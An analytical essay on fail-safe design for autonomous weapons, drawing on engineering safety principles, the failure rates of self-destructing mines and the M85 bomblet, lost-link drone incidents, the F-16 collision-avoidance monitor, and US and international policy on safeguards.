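On a train with air brakes, compressed air holds the brakes off. If a hose splits or a carriage breaks away, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), a set of lecture notes for engineering students, lists the air brake among passive safeguards, which rely on physical principles and do not need to detect the fault. An active safeguard, such as a gas detector that closes a valve, has to detect the danger and then respond, and it can fail at either step.

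Being fail-safe is different from being reliable, which means rarely failing. A train whose brake hose splits every month is unreliable, but it is still fail-safe because it stops each time. A brake that works a million times and then fails to stop the train is very reliable but not fail-safe.

An aircraft in flight can't stop as a train can, so its critical systems often have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* applies the term to an automatic landing system that can still complete the landing if something fails below a set height. Such systems need spare computers and sensors. Aviation engineers also use "fail-safe" more loosely, to include spare parts and damage control. Leveson's example is an engine mount that gives way under violent vibration, so the engine drops off before it can destroy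 the wing.

A foolproof machine prevents its users from making mistakes, like a plug that fits only one way round. The machine may still be dangerous when a part breaks.

In everyday speech, "fail-safe" often means unable to fail. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the word this way when it warns that "no technology is fail-safe". The air brake is fail-safe in the engineers' sense, although it sometimes fails.

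The engineers' definition of fail-safe doesn't specify which conditions are safe for each machine. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in an international dictionary of electrical engineering, notes that these should be defined for each application. The US Department of Energy's *Fail-Safe* definition adds that the system must become safe and remain safe. A drone that lands in a field when its battery runs down has stopped attacking, but it may kill a child who picks it up if its warhead is still live.

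### Four premises and the objections to them

The argument for building combat robots this way runs as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee every error a combat robot will make, or remove them all by testing.
2. The harm from such an error is grave, and nobody can undo it.
3. There may be no one to blame afterwards, and blaming someone would not bring back the dead.
4. People who expose others to grave harm must limit it in advance, as far as they reasonably can.

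It follows that the people who build and field a combat robot must limit in advance what an error can do.

The main objection to the premise about foresight comes from researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They argue that good design, constant training and a preoccupation with failure can make even very dangerous technology extremely safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow, by contrast, argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly.

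In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and let a third of the reactor's cooling water escape. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck valve.

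A better organisation might have noticed the closed valve, as the optimists could argue, but the premise is only that some errors will remain, and a robot out of radio contact has no attentive crew to catch them. Three Mile Island is a bigger problem for the argument's conclusion, because the relief valve was itself a safety device. UNIDIR points out that added safeguards can cause accidents by making a system more complicated and by encouraging people to take risks.

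One objection to the premise about grave harm is that it applies to every weapon. A stray artillery shell also kills people irreversibly, and a robot's failure to fire may do so too. Scharre answers by comparing how much damage weapons can do before anyone can correct them. His examples are two weapons that attack radars, the American HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. Suppose both have the same flaw and mistake a civilian radar for a military one. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place its user chose, so it could hit a civilian radar only if one were close to its path. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and is much more likely to find one. A reusable drone with the same flaw and several missiles could keep attacking civilian radars until it had fired them all. The premise is therefore true of many weapons, but the case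 for limits grows with the time, area and ammunition a weapon has.

One objection to the premise about blame is that somebody usually is to blame, since most unintended engagements involve a careless engineer, a reckless commander or an army that adopted a bad weapon. Even if so, the argument still holds, because it does not depend on a responsibility gap. Convicting a guilty commander would not help the people her robot killed. A sceptic might still say that the threat of punishment gives armies enough reason to make their weapons safe, so nobody has to prescribe how. That reply would be more convincing if courts regularly punished officers or made states pay for such deaths.

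The last premise may be too strict or too lenient. If the people fielding a robot cannot limit its errors adequately, the duty to limit harm seems to require them not to use it. UNIDIR suggests that fail-safe measures for autonomous weapons may turn out to be "a pipe dream" and describes a ban as one alternative. The word "reasonably" in the premise may also leave room for an army's other aims. For example, a commander planning a surprise attack may want her drones to keep radio silence, although this prevents anyone from checking on them. The argument is therefore best read as setting a condition for using combat robots, not as showing that any particular robot can meet it.

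### Whether combat has a safe state

Leveson says that a system can move to a safe state only if such a state exists and the system has enough time to reach it after detecting the hazard. A nuclear reactor can shut down, and a spacecraft cruising between planets can switch to a sleep mode. For a robot patrolling the fence of a depot, holding fire is close to a safe state. An intruder may get in, but nobody dies just because the robot did nothing.

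Holding fire is dangerous for a ship under missile attack. Lin and colleagues defend the Phalanx gun's freedom to fire without human approval partly by arguing that it is a last line of defence against an imminent threat. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. If the gun shuts down because two of its sensors disagree, the crew may die before anyone can restart it. The ship needs something closer to a fail-operational defence, such as a second gun with its own radar.

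But continuing to fire can also be dangerous, as it was for the sailors on the Missouri. Leveson's list of fallback states includes partial shutdown, in which a system stops some functions and keeps others. For example, a ship's gun could keep firing at the open sea while a physical stop prevented it from turning towards a friendly vessel. Richard Young believed the gun at Lohatlha lacked end-stops, which would have served the same purpose.

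A munition already falling on a town has little time to respond to a change and no obviously safe state. A bomb dropped from 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to reach the ground, ignoring air resistance. If its software detects that the target has changed, the bomb might explode in the air, fall without exploding, or steer towards a park. Exploding at a great height may spare the town, but exploding just above the roofs may kill more people than hitting the intended building. A bomb that falls without exploding may still crush someone, and may leave explosives in the street. Leveson warns that destruct devices can do harm if they go off by accident.

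Planners can sometimes create a safe state before the mission starts. The early Apollo missions flew to the Moon on a path that would bring the spacecraft back to Earth if its engine failed to fire on arrival. A drone's planners could similarly route it over water, so that it falls into the sea if the motor stops, and keep the warhead unarmed until it is near the target. Leveson recommends the same delay in arming missiles. These precautions work much better on the way to the target than once the drone is diving at it.

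Someone also has to decide when the robot should use each fallback. Dropping out of the air can be a good choice over the sea but is a bad one over a crowded beach. If the robot has to recognise the beach, a fault in its recognition software can defeat the safeguard. A rule based on position and altitude is less flexible but depends on fewer things going right.

### Faults the robot detects and mistakes it does not

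A robot can detect many of its own faults, such as a falling battery voltage, a failed camera or a lost radio link. Engineers often add a watchdog timer, a countdown that the main computer has to keep restarting. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a protective action, such as cutting power to the gun.

None of these devices would have saved the mourners whom the well-tested drone mistook for a gun crew. Its battery, camera and computer were all working, and a watchdog timer cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a correct identification. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition programs identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Those programs are long obsolete, so the experiment is little guide to error rates today, but it shows that a program can make an absurd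 mistake with high confidence.

A robot can cause harm even when its software has no mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a hypothetical walking robot, loaded with explosives, that uses satellite navigation to reach a military outpost. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot arrives at the right coordinates and explodes. The person who sent it may have had good information at the time. Because every component worked correctly, a fault detector would have found nothing wrong, but someone looking at the site just before the explosion could have prevented it.

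One response is to add a second program that checks the first. Suppose that each wrongly identifies a civilian as a target in 1 scene out of 100, and the robot fires only if both identify a target. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 scene out of 10,000, but if the second program is a copy of the first, both will still be wrong in 1 out of 100. NASA likewise warns that identical backups on a spacecraft may not help if unexpected conditions make the main system misbehave. Different backups can work much better. A heat sensor, for example, might give a different answer from a camera about whether a tarpaulin covers a rocket launcher. But Leveson notes that a monitor can share a mistaken assumption with the machine it checks. For example, two different programs may both classify any group of men around a long object as a gun crew.

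Limits that work without detecting the mistake are more reliable. A drone with two small warheads cannot attack five funerals, however confident its software is, and one that can fly for only ten minutes cannot search a whole district. Such operating limits, which restrict where, for how long and against what a weapon may act, work somewhat like the air brake because nobody has to notice the error first. But they don't make the drone fail-safe against a confident mistake, because it does not move to a safe state when it makes one. They only limit the damage, which may still include several deaths.

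### When a safeguard does more harm than good

Safeguards can also stop a robot when nothing is wrong. An error or something the enemy does may cause such a spurious stop. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a robot fails in 1 mission out of 1,000 and kills 20 civilians each time. A safeguard that averts 90% of these failures saves 0.9 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.018 lives per mission on average. Suppose the safeguard also causes a spurious stop in 1 mission out of 100, and each stop results in the death of one soldier the robot was protecting. The safeguard then causes an average of 0.01 deaths per mission, fewer than it prevents. If the enemy learns to trigger it in 1 mission out of 10, perhaps by jamming a signal the robot needs, that average rises to 0.1 and the safeguard does net harm. The deaths caused and prevented are equal when spurious stops occur in 1.8% of missions,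 or about 1 in 56.

| Per 1,000 missions | Civilians saved | Soldiers lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious stops in 1 mission of 100 | 18 | 10 | 8 lives saved |
| Enemy triggers stops in 1 mission of 10 | 18 | 100 | 82 lives lost |
| Same enemy, but the robot fails in 1 mission of 100 | 180 | 100 | 80 lives saved |

The last row matters because nobody is likely to know the failure rate. A robot could complete 1,000 missions without a failure and still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the safeguard would save 54 civilians but lead to the deaths of 100 soldiers. In an unfamiliar town, however, the failure rate could be higher than 1 in 100.

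In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) gives a reason not to rely entirely on such calculations. He imagines a ship that experts have calculated to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, with possibly disastrous results. He distinguishes risks, whose probabilities are known, from uncertainties, whose probabilities are not. It is hard to see how a calculation could accurately allow for its own errors.

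His argument supports fitting safeguards against failures that nobody has thought of. It is harder to apply to combat robots because a shutdown device can get soldiers killed, whereas lifeboats rarely sink ships. The estimate of how often an enemy will trigger the device may also be wrong. Uncertainty therefore favours safeguards that do little harm when they act needlessly, and safeguards that an enemy cannot trigger. For example, a drone that carries only two warheads has no ammunition alarm for an enemy to set off, but the limit means that it destroys fewer targets on every mission.

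People may also respond to a safeguard by taking bigger risks. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Suppose the safeguard reassures commanders so much that they send the robot into crowded streets, where a failure kills 200 people instead of 20. The tenth of failures it does not avert would then cause 0.1 × 0.001 × 200 = 0.02 expected deaths per mission. That is the same as with no safeguard in the original area, and spurious stops would add to the losses.

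### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

The calculation treats a soldier's death as equal to a civilian's, which many people would dispute. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some extra danger to protect civilians, since soldiers carry weapons and civilians have done nothing to lose their immunity from attack. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state may put the safety of its own soldiers before that of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control.

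In the example, this dispute makes fairly little difference. With spurious stops in 1 mission of 100, the safeguard spares 18 civilians but leads to the deaths of 10 soldiers, so only someone who counts a soldier as worth at least 1.8 civilians would reject it. If the enemy triggers stops in 1 mission of 10, 100 soldiers die and the same 18 civilians are spared, so only someone willing to lose more than five soldiers for each civilian spared would keep it. Views between these extremes give the same answers as equal weighting. If the numbers of soldiers and civilians were closer, the decision would depend on the ethical dispute.

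The law also restricts what an army may count when it weighs a safeguard's effects. According to Communications of the ACM, violations of the law of war "must trump utilitarian calculations", so an army cannot justify attacking civilians unlawfully by pointing to the soldiers it saved. An honest mistake may not be a violation, however, and the duty to take feasible precautions leaves some room for weighing a safeguard's effects. Even if keeping the safeguard would lead to the deaths of a great many soldiers, the army has alternatives to removing it. It could protect the signal against jamming, send a piloted drone or keep the robot away from the town.

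If the robot is shooting down missiles aimed at a city, a spurious stop kills civilians too. Then nobody has to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, but a single stop may kill far more than one person.

### Leaving out a safeguard

Engineers can reasonably say that they did not foresee the attack on the funeral, but they cannot deny foreseeing errors of some kind. A limit on the number of attacks works without anyone knowing which error will occur, so engineers know enough to be at fault for leaving it out. They also have enough control, because they or the officials who set the requirements decide whether to fit it.

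Suppose the drone attacks four funerals in one afternoon because of the same unforeseen mistake. Its makers had considered a device that would lock the weapon after one attack until someone checked the result, but left it out to save a little weight. If everyone took proper care in training and testing the software, perhaps nobody is to blame for the first attack. But whoever left out the lock can be blamed for the other three, which it would have prevented. The families at those three funerals also know exactly what harm the omission did them, which the victims of careless testing do not.

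Omitting the safeguard is a fault only if it was available, would probably have worked and was not too burdensome. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability. Leaving out the safeguard in the example would therefore be negligent if spurious stops were rare, but not if the makers had good evidence that the enemy could cause them in 1 mission out of 10. Makers who never looked into this could not use it as an excuse, even if the enemy later turned out to be able to cause such stops.

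A safeguard may be missing because the engineer left it out, the procurement officer refused to pay for it, or the commander ordered her crew to switch it off, so different people may be at fault. Lin and colleagues say that a procurement officer or manufacturer, rather than the commander, might be responsible if inadequate testing let a design problem through. The same reasoning applies to a missing safeguard that the commander could not have known about. A commander who has a safeguard switched off for convenience is at fault, but the designer may share the blame. Leveson observes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system if it lets them resume work quickly and easily. A designer whose device takes an hour to reset after every false alarm should expect soldiers to disable it.

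UNIDIR quotes the ethicist Deborah Johnson, who argues that technical complexity alone does not create a responsibility gap. People can choose whether to build machines that stay well within human control or machines that nobody can understand or control, and they can be held accountable for that choice. But UNIDIR warns that naming designers and operators as responsible for machines they cannot reasonably understand may only make them scapegoats. An engineer can fairly be held responsible for leaving out a lock she knew how to build. But if she fitted every reasonable safeguard and the drone still killed the people at the first funeral, the duty to limit harm gives no reason to blame her for their deaths.

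Investigators would also need to know which safeguards the makers considered and why they rejected them, but armies and manufacturers usually keep such records to themselves. A proposal in Communications of the ACM would require anyone who wants an exception to a ban on autonomous weapons to ensure that the weapon is controllable and accept accountability for it. If a similar rule applied without a ban, an army that left out a safeguard would have to show why it had judged the robot safe enough without it, even if nobody had proved that the robot needed one.

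## Automatic safeguards and how well they have worked

Whether an army was wrong to leave out a safeguard depends partly on whether the safeguard would have worked. Armed forces have used automatic safeguards for more than a century, mostly in mines. In Kuwait and Lebanon, clearance teams found that far more of these weapons had failed to destroy themselves than their makers and users had claimed. An automatic system in fighter aircraft has worked much better, but the reasons for its success apply only partly to combat robots.

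The main kinds of automatic safeguard are as follows:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Safe state | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | A timer runs out | The weapon blows itself up | The timer or detonator does not work, or someone is standing nearby |
| Self-deactivation | A battery or other vital part runs out | The weapon cannot fire, but still contains explosive | Heat or a blow sets off the explosive |
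| Time and area limits | A clock, or a position near a boundary | The weapon locks, turns back or destroys itself | False navigation signals, or civilians inside the boundary |
| Lost-link procedure | No signal from the operator for a set time | The robot circles, returns or lands | A software fault, or an enemy who jams the link on purpose |
| Independent monitor | A second system predicts that the robot will break a fixed rule | The monitor takes over the controls or cuts power to the weapon | The monitor relies on a bad sensor or a false assumption |

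### Mines that have to go dead

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many broke loose and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that these mines had killed more than 500 Chinese civilians. The conference's eighth convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

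The convention applies only if every country fighting in a war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, but it has influenced customary law, which also binds countries that never signed. It covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's noise or magnetism. Rules for combat robots could become outdated in the same way if they cover only one technology.

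The Amended Mines Protocol, formally *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that at most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The protocol has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties to it.

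The protocol allows up to 1,000 of every 10,000 such mines to remain unexploded after a month, and up to 10 to still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails as often as allowed, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). It can do this only if whatever stopped a mine from destroying itself did not also disable the backup. The limits apply to the mines' design, and an army can meet them on paper without anyone counting mines in a field.

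### What the Gulf War mines left behind

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gator mines, which aircraft drop in clusters. After landing, each mine tests its own circuits, and about 1 in 200 fails the test and blows up at once. The rest stay live for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting, and then explode. If a mine does not explode, its battery should run out within 120 days.

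*Military Operations* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared the military's claims for self-destructing mines with what a clearance company found in Kuwait. The Department of Defense claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time. Its testers had tried almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and reported that none were live afterwards. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but only in conditions like those on the proving ground.

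At the claimed rate, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have remained unexploded. Conventional Munitions Systems, the company clearing the area, reported finding 1,977 in just one of the battlefield's seven sectors. About 150 of its employees were retired American bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid the company by the area cleared, not per item found, so it had no obvious reason to inflate the count. A Defense Department official who managed mine programmes visited the operation and thought its records thorough and accurate.

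In its response to the draft, the Department of Defense (2002) complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation. It also suspected that the company had misidentified some of the mines. The company's report of finding 746 anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery supports this suspicion, because the armed forces said they had fired only 432. Either the company misidentified many of these mines or the forces fired more than they recorded.

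The large discrepancy remains even without the artillery mines. The company found 1,046 Gator mines, and the services reported dropping 116,770. That is a failure rate of at least 0.9%, about 90 times the claimed rate, not counting any Gator mines left elsewhere. Even if nine out of ten identifications were wrong, the failure rate would still be about nine times the claimed rate. Poor records of how many mines the forces used cannot explain the discrepancy either. The forces took about 2.2 million mines of all types to the war. Even if all of these had been Gators and the forces had dropped every one, 1,046 failures would be nearly five times the claimed rate.

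The count does not show how many of these mines could still have killed someone, because some may have had dead batteries. Former employees told GAO they treated the mines as dangerous. They also said some Gator mines seemed to explode without any cause more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat. The military attributed no American casualties to its own mines, but it could not identify the type of mine or other munition that had caused 142 casualties.

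Other American military documents gave much higher failure rates than 1 in 10,000. According to a 1998 army manual, 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In one test of a different mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, although the testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode. GAO noted that all American mines since 1970 had used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation, so a weakness in one type might affect the others.

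Even a perfect timer protects only people who arrive after it runs out. The US Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an army report written after the war, and American ground units then found themselves driving through the minefields. A combat robot with a two-hour limit poses a similar danger to anyone who does not know it is there.

### The bomblet that was supposed to fail less than 1% of the time

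The M85 is an Israeli bomblet, one of the small bombs that cluster munitions scatter. An ordinary 155-millimetre artillery shell carries 49 of them. Each should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, a slow-burning fuse should set it off about 15 seconds after the bomblet starts to arm. Several armies and manufacturers claimed that fewer than 1% remained unexploded, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%.

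King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, checked the claim in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired these bomblets in 2006. They confirmed 19 places where M85s had fallen and studied six of them in detail. Each shell leaves an empty case and a base unit on the ground, so they could count the shells that had opened normally and multiply by 49 to estimate the number of bomblets. Clearance teams searched for unexploded ones on and below the surface. Three sites gave firm results:

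- At least 19 of at most 196 bomblets had failed near the village of Aytarun.
- At a second site near Aytarun, 17 of 147 had failed.
- In a valley in the Sur district, 6 of 49 had failed.

The combined figure is 42 of 392, or about 10.7%. The true average for Lebanon may have been lower, because clearance organisations had reported these sites only after finding unexploded bomblets there, so a site where every bomblet exploded would not have been on the list. King and colleagues do not claim to have measured an average. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that opposed cluster munitions, published the study. The Norwegian government, which was leading talks on a ban, funded it.

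Even so, the way the sites were chosen can hardly explain the whole difference. At a failure rate of 1%, four shells should leave about two unexploded bomblets, but these four left 19. The study also left out 43 bomblets from shells that had opened too low or not at all, although these were just as dangerous to farmers. The hard ground in Lebanon also made failures less likely, since bomblets fail more often in mud or thick vegetation.

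The table shows how many of every 10,000 munitions each rate would leave unexploded:

| Munition and basis of the rate | Rate | Left per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mines, legal limit after 30 days | 10% at most | 1,000 |
| The same mines, legal limit for those still working after 120 days | 0.1% at most | 10 |
| American scatterable mines, official claim | 0.01% | 1 |
| Gator mines found in one sector of Kuwait | at least 0.9% | at least 90 |
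| American scatterable mines, army manual | 2% to 5% | 200 to 500 |
| M85, claim | under 1% | under 100 |
| M85, three sites in Lebanon | 10.7% | about 1,070 |

### Why the M85's backup did not work

The M85's self-destruct fuse relies on the same arming process and detonator as its impact mechanism. A spinning shell throws the bomblet out, a ribbon unfurls and unscrews a pin, and a small slide then moves to line up the detonator. If the slide jams, neither system can set off the bomblet. King and colleagues count at least 20 ways for the arming process to fail before either system can work. Many of the bomblets they examined had a crushed slot, a torn ribbon or other damage from being thrown out of the shell.

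Such shared parts limit how much a backup can help. Let *c* be the chance that a shared part fails, *a* the chance that the impact mechanism fails on its own, and *b* the same for the self-destruct fuse. If these failures are independent, the chance that the bomblet stays unexploded is *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 5% and there are no shared parts, only 0.25% of bomblets would stay unexploded. If the shared parts fail 10% of the time, about 10.2% would, and even a perfect self-destruct fuse would reduce that only to 10%.

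Tests made the backup self-destruct fuse look better than it was. Testers usually fired onto hard ground, where the impact mechanism works best, so the fuse was seldom needed. The M85 did leave fewer unexploded bomblets in Lebanon than older American types without self-destruction, but King and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the fuse, because the M85s were also newer and better made.

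Some manufacturers counted only armed bomblets as dangerous duds, but this distinction is also doubtful. When Norwegian testers put unarmed M85 duds in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, 19.4% exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*. A child who finds an unarmed bomblet may handle it just as roughly and be killed.

Norwegian People's Aid argues in *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* that no new bomblet technology has disproved the study's findings. The charity opposes cluster munitions, but a government that claims its newer bomblets are better could publish a count of unexploded ones from a battlefield. Israel fired around four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, so even an actual failure rate of 1% would have left about 40,000 unexploded.

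### Limits on time and place

A time limit is the simplest to enforce, because an enemy cannot easily interfere with a clock. An area limit depends on the robot's ability to tell where it is. Its computer repeatedly compares its position with a stored boundary, and the robot has to react before reaching that boundary. A drone that flies at 40 metres a second, needs five seconds to turn round, and may be 100 metres away from its calculated position would have to start turning 300 metres inside the boundary. In a zone 600 metres across, it would have no room left to fly.

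Satellite navigation is usually accurate to within a few metres, but an enemy can jam it or send false signals that shift the calculated position by kilometres. A robot can compare the signals with its own motion sensors and lock its weapon if the two do not match, but the enemy can then disarm it by jamming the signals. If the robot relies on its motion sensors alone, small errors add up and it may leave its permitted area without detecting that it has done so. Designers can reduce this danger by shrinking the permitted area as the robot's position becomes less certain.

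Some automatic limits need very little information to work. In October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 of the 87 men on board. Many later torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if they turn back towards the submarine that fired them. The device only has to measure the turn, so it works whatever caused the torpedo to go off course. It protects the submarine's crew, but not a civilian ship ahead of the torpedo.

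### When the radio link is lost

If a military drone receives no signal for a set number of seconds, it typically climbs or circles to regain contact. If this fails, it follows a stored route home or to a place where it can land or crash without hurting anyone. On an armed robot, the procedure should also lock the weapon, because a drone that can still fire on its way home is not safe.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It should have turned back automatically, but a software fault prevented it. The helicopter flew about 37 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control and landed it. In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper attack drone over Afghanistan and had a fighter shoot it down before it could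 leave the country. This backup did not depend on the drone's own systems, but few armies could keep a fighter near every robot.

An enemy can also exploit a procedure that works. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed its communications link and then sent it false satellite signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no independent evidence has confirmed the engineer's account. A safer procedure would use more than one navigation method, so that false satellite signals alone could not redirect the drone.

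Jamming is so common in Ukraine that a drone that turned back whenever it lost contact would seldom reach its target. Ukraine's target-lock drones therefore continue the attack when they lose their link. This is easier to defend if a pilot marked a warehouse seconds before the link failed than if the robot is searching for its own targets, because jamming then cuts off the only person who could stop it. A compromise would let the robot finish an attack that a person had approved, but not start another. The army would have to forgo some attacks on legitimate targets, and conditions at the approved target could still change in the seconds before the strike.

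### A monitor that pulls aircraft out of dives

An independent monitor watches the main system and takes over if that system is about to break a fixed rule. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing one in its F-16 fighters, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Fighter pilots sometimes faint in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. The system works as follows:

1. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and climbed hard.
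2. It compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If the escape path is about to touch the ground, it takes the controls and carries out the manoeuvre.
4. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 dived at more than 1,100 kilometres an hour while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system took over and pulled it up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

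The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to avoid interfering with the pilot, and their third was to prevent a crash. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot would already have pulled up. As a result, unwanted interventions are rare, and pilots have little reason to switch it off. It can still fail if the map or the aircraft's calculated position is wrong.

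An automatic system that acts on faulty information can kill people. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

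The F-16 system has an easier job than a combat robot's monitor would, because mountains do not move, flying into one is always a mistake, and climbing nearly always leads to safety. A robot's monitor would have no map of where civilians are. Like Arkin's governor, it would be most reliable when enforcing rules that do not depend on recognising people, such as cutting the gun's power after two attacks.

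### What the United States requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. They must test weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions before continuing.

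The rule about time and area comes close to requiring a fail-safe design, since a robot that exceeds the limit without a radio link cannot receive instructions and would have to stop. But the robot can comply with the rule only if it detects that it has exceeded the limit. The directive also requires that people be able to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. It sets no maximum failure rate, and its policy section does not specify which devices a weapon must have.

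The Federation of American Scientists explains that the 2012 edition counted jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as causes of failure, along with faults in the weapon. Its definition of an unintended engagement included hitting the intended target but causing unacceptable harm to people nearby.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt. A weapon also needs a new review if changes to its software or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. This makes it harder to rely on tests of an older program, though the officials still have to decide which changes are large enough to require a review. The directive does not apply to mines, so a mine that fails to self-destruct would not breach it.

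In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An annual review could keep the rules current as software changes, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

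### What the governmental experts agreed on technical limits

The experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva had already agreed in a 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can attack and how long, where and on what scale it operates. The United States and several allies had also proposed self-destruction and self-deactivation to reduce harm to civilians. Neither the report nor the proposal set a failure rate.

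The experts did not immediately publish the text they adopted in September 2026, so it was unclear at first which of these measures they had kept. If the text leaves out design and development, as Human Rights Watch reports, it misses the stages at which engineers build in safeguards. A commander can order a robot to stop after an hour, but only engineers can make a self-destruct fuse work independently of the main one. A text that governs only use would leave such design decisions to each government. States could add figures like those in the mines protocol to a later agreement, though experience with the M85 suggests that they would also have to agree on how to test whether weapons meet them.

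### From mines to robots that choose targets

The record of mines and bomblets applies most directly to the live warheads that robots leave behind. If an army launched 10,000 drones and 5% came down with live warheads, people would have to find and clear 500. A mine usually stays close to where it landed, but a drone may fall anywhere along its route, so it should transmit its position before its power runs out.

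Timers are better at preventing deaths from old mines than at preventing mistaken attacks by robots. Much of the civilian harm from a mine comes after the fighting, when it has no military use, so destroying it after two weeks can prevent many deaths with little military loss. A drone does its harm while it is searching, and a two-hour limit would not have stopped it from attacking a funeral in the first ten minutes. A shorter limit makes the drone less likely to find a funeral, but also less likely to find a real gun crew.

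Robots have some advantages over mines. Many can return, so engineers can inspect those that failed or nearly failed. A robot can also check its safeguards before each mission and stay grounded if one is broken, whereas nobody can test a bomblet's detonator and then use it again. But a robot's limits often exist only in software, where a hurried officer or a faulty update can remove them. Limits built into the hardware, such as a small fuel tank or a mechanical stop on a gun, are harder to remove.

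The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions rejected proposals that a self-destruct device should be enough to exempt bomblets like the M85. They did exempt weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, for example, releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles on their own. Even if both failed, the shell would leave two unexploded submunitions, while an M85 shell leaves about five at the failure rate found in Lebanon.

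## The human supervisor and the off switch as safeguards

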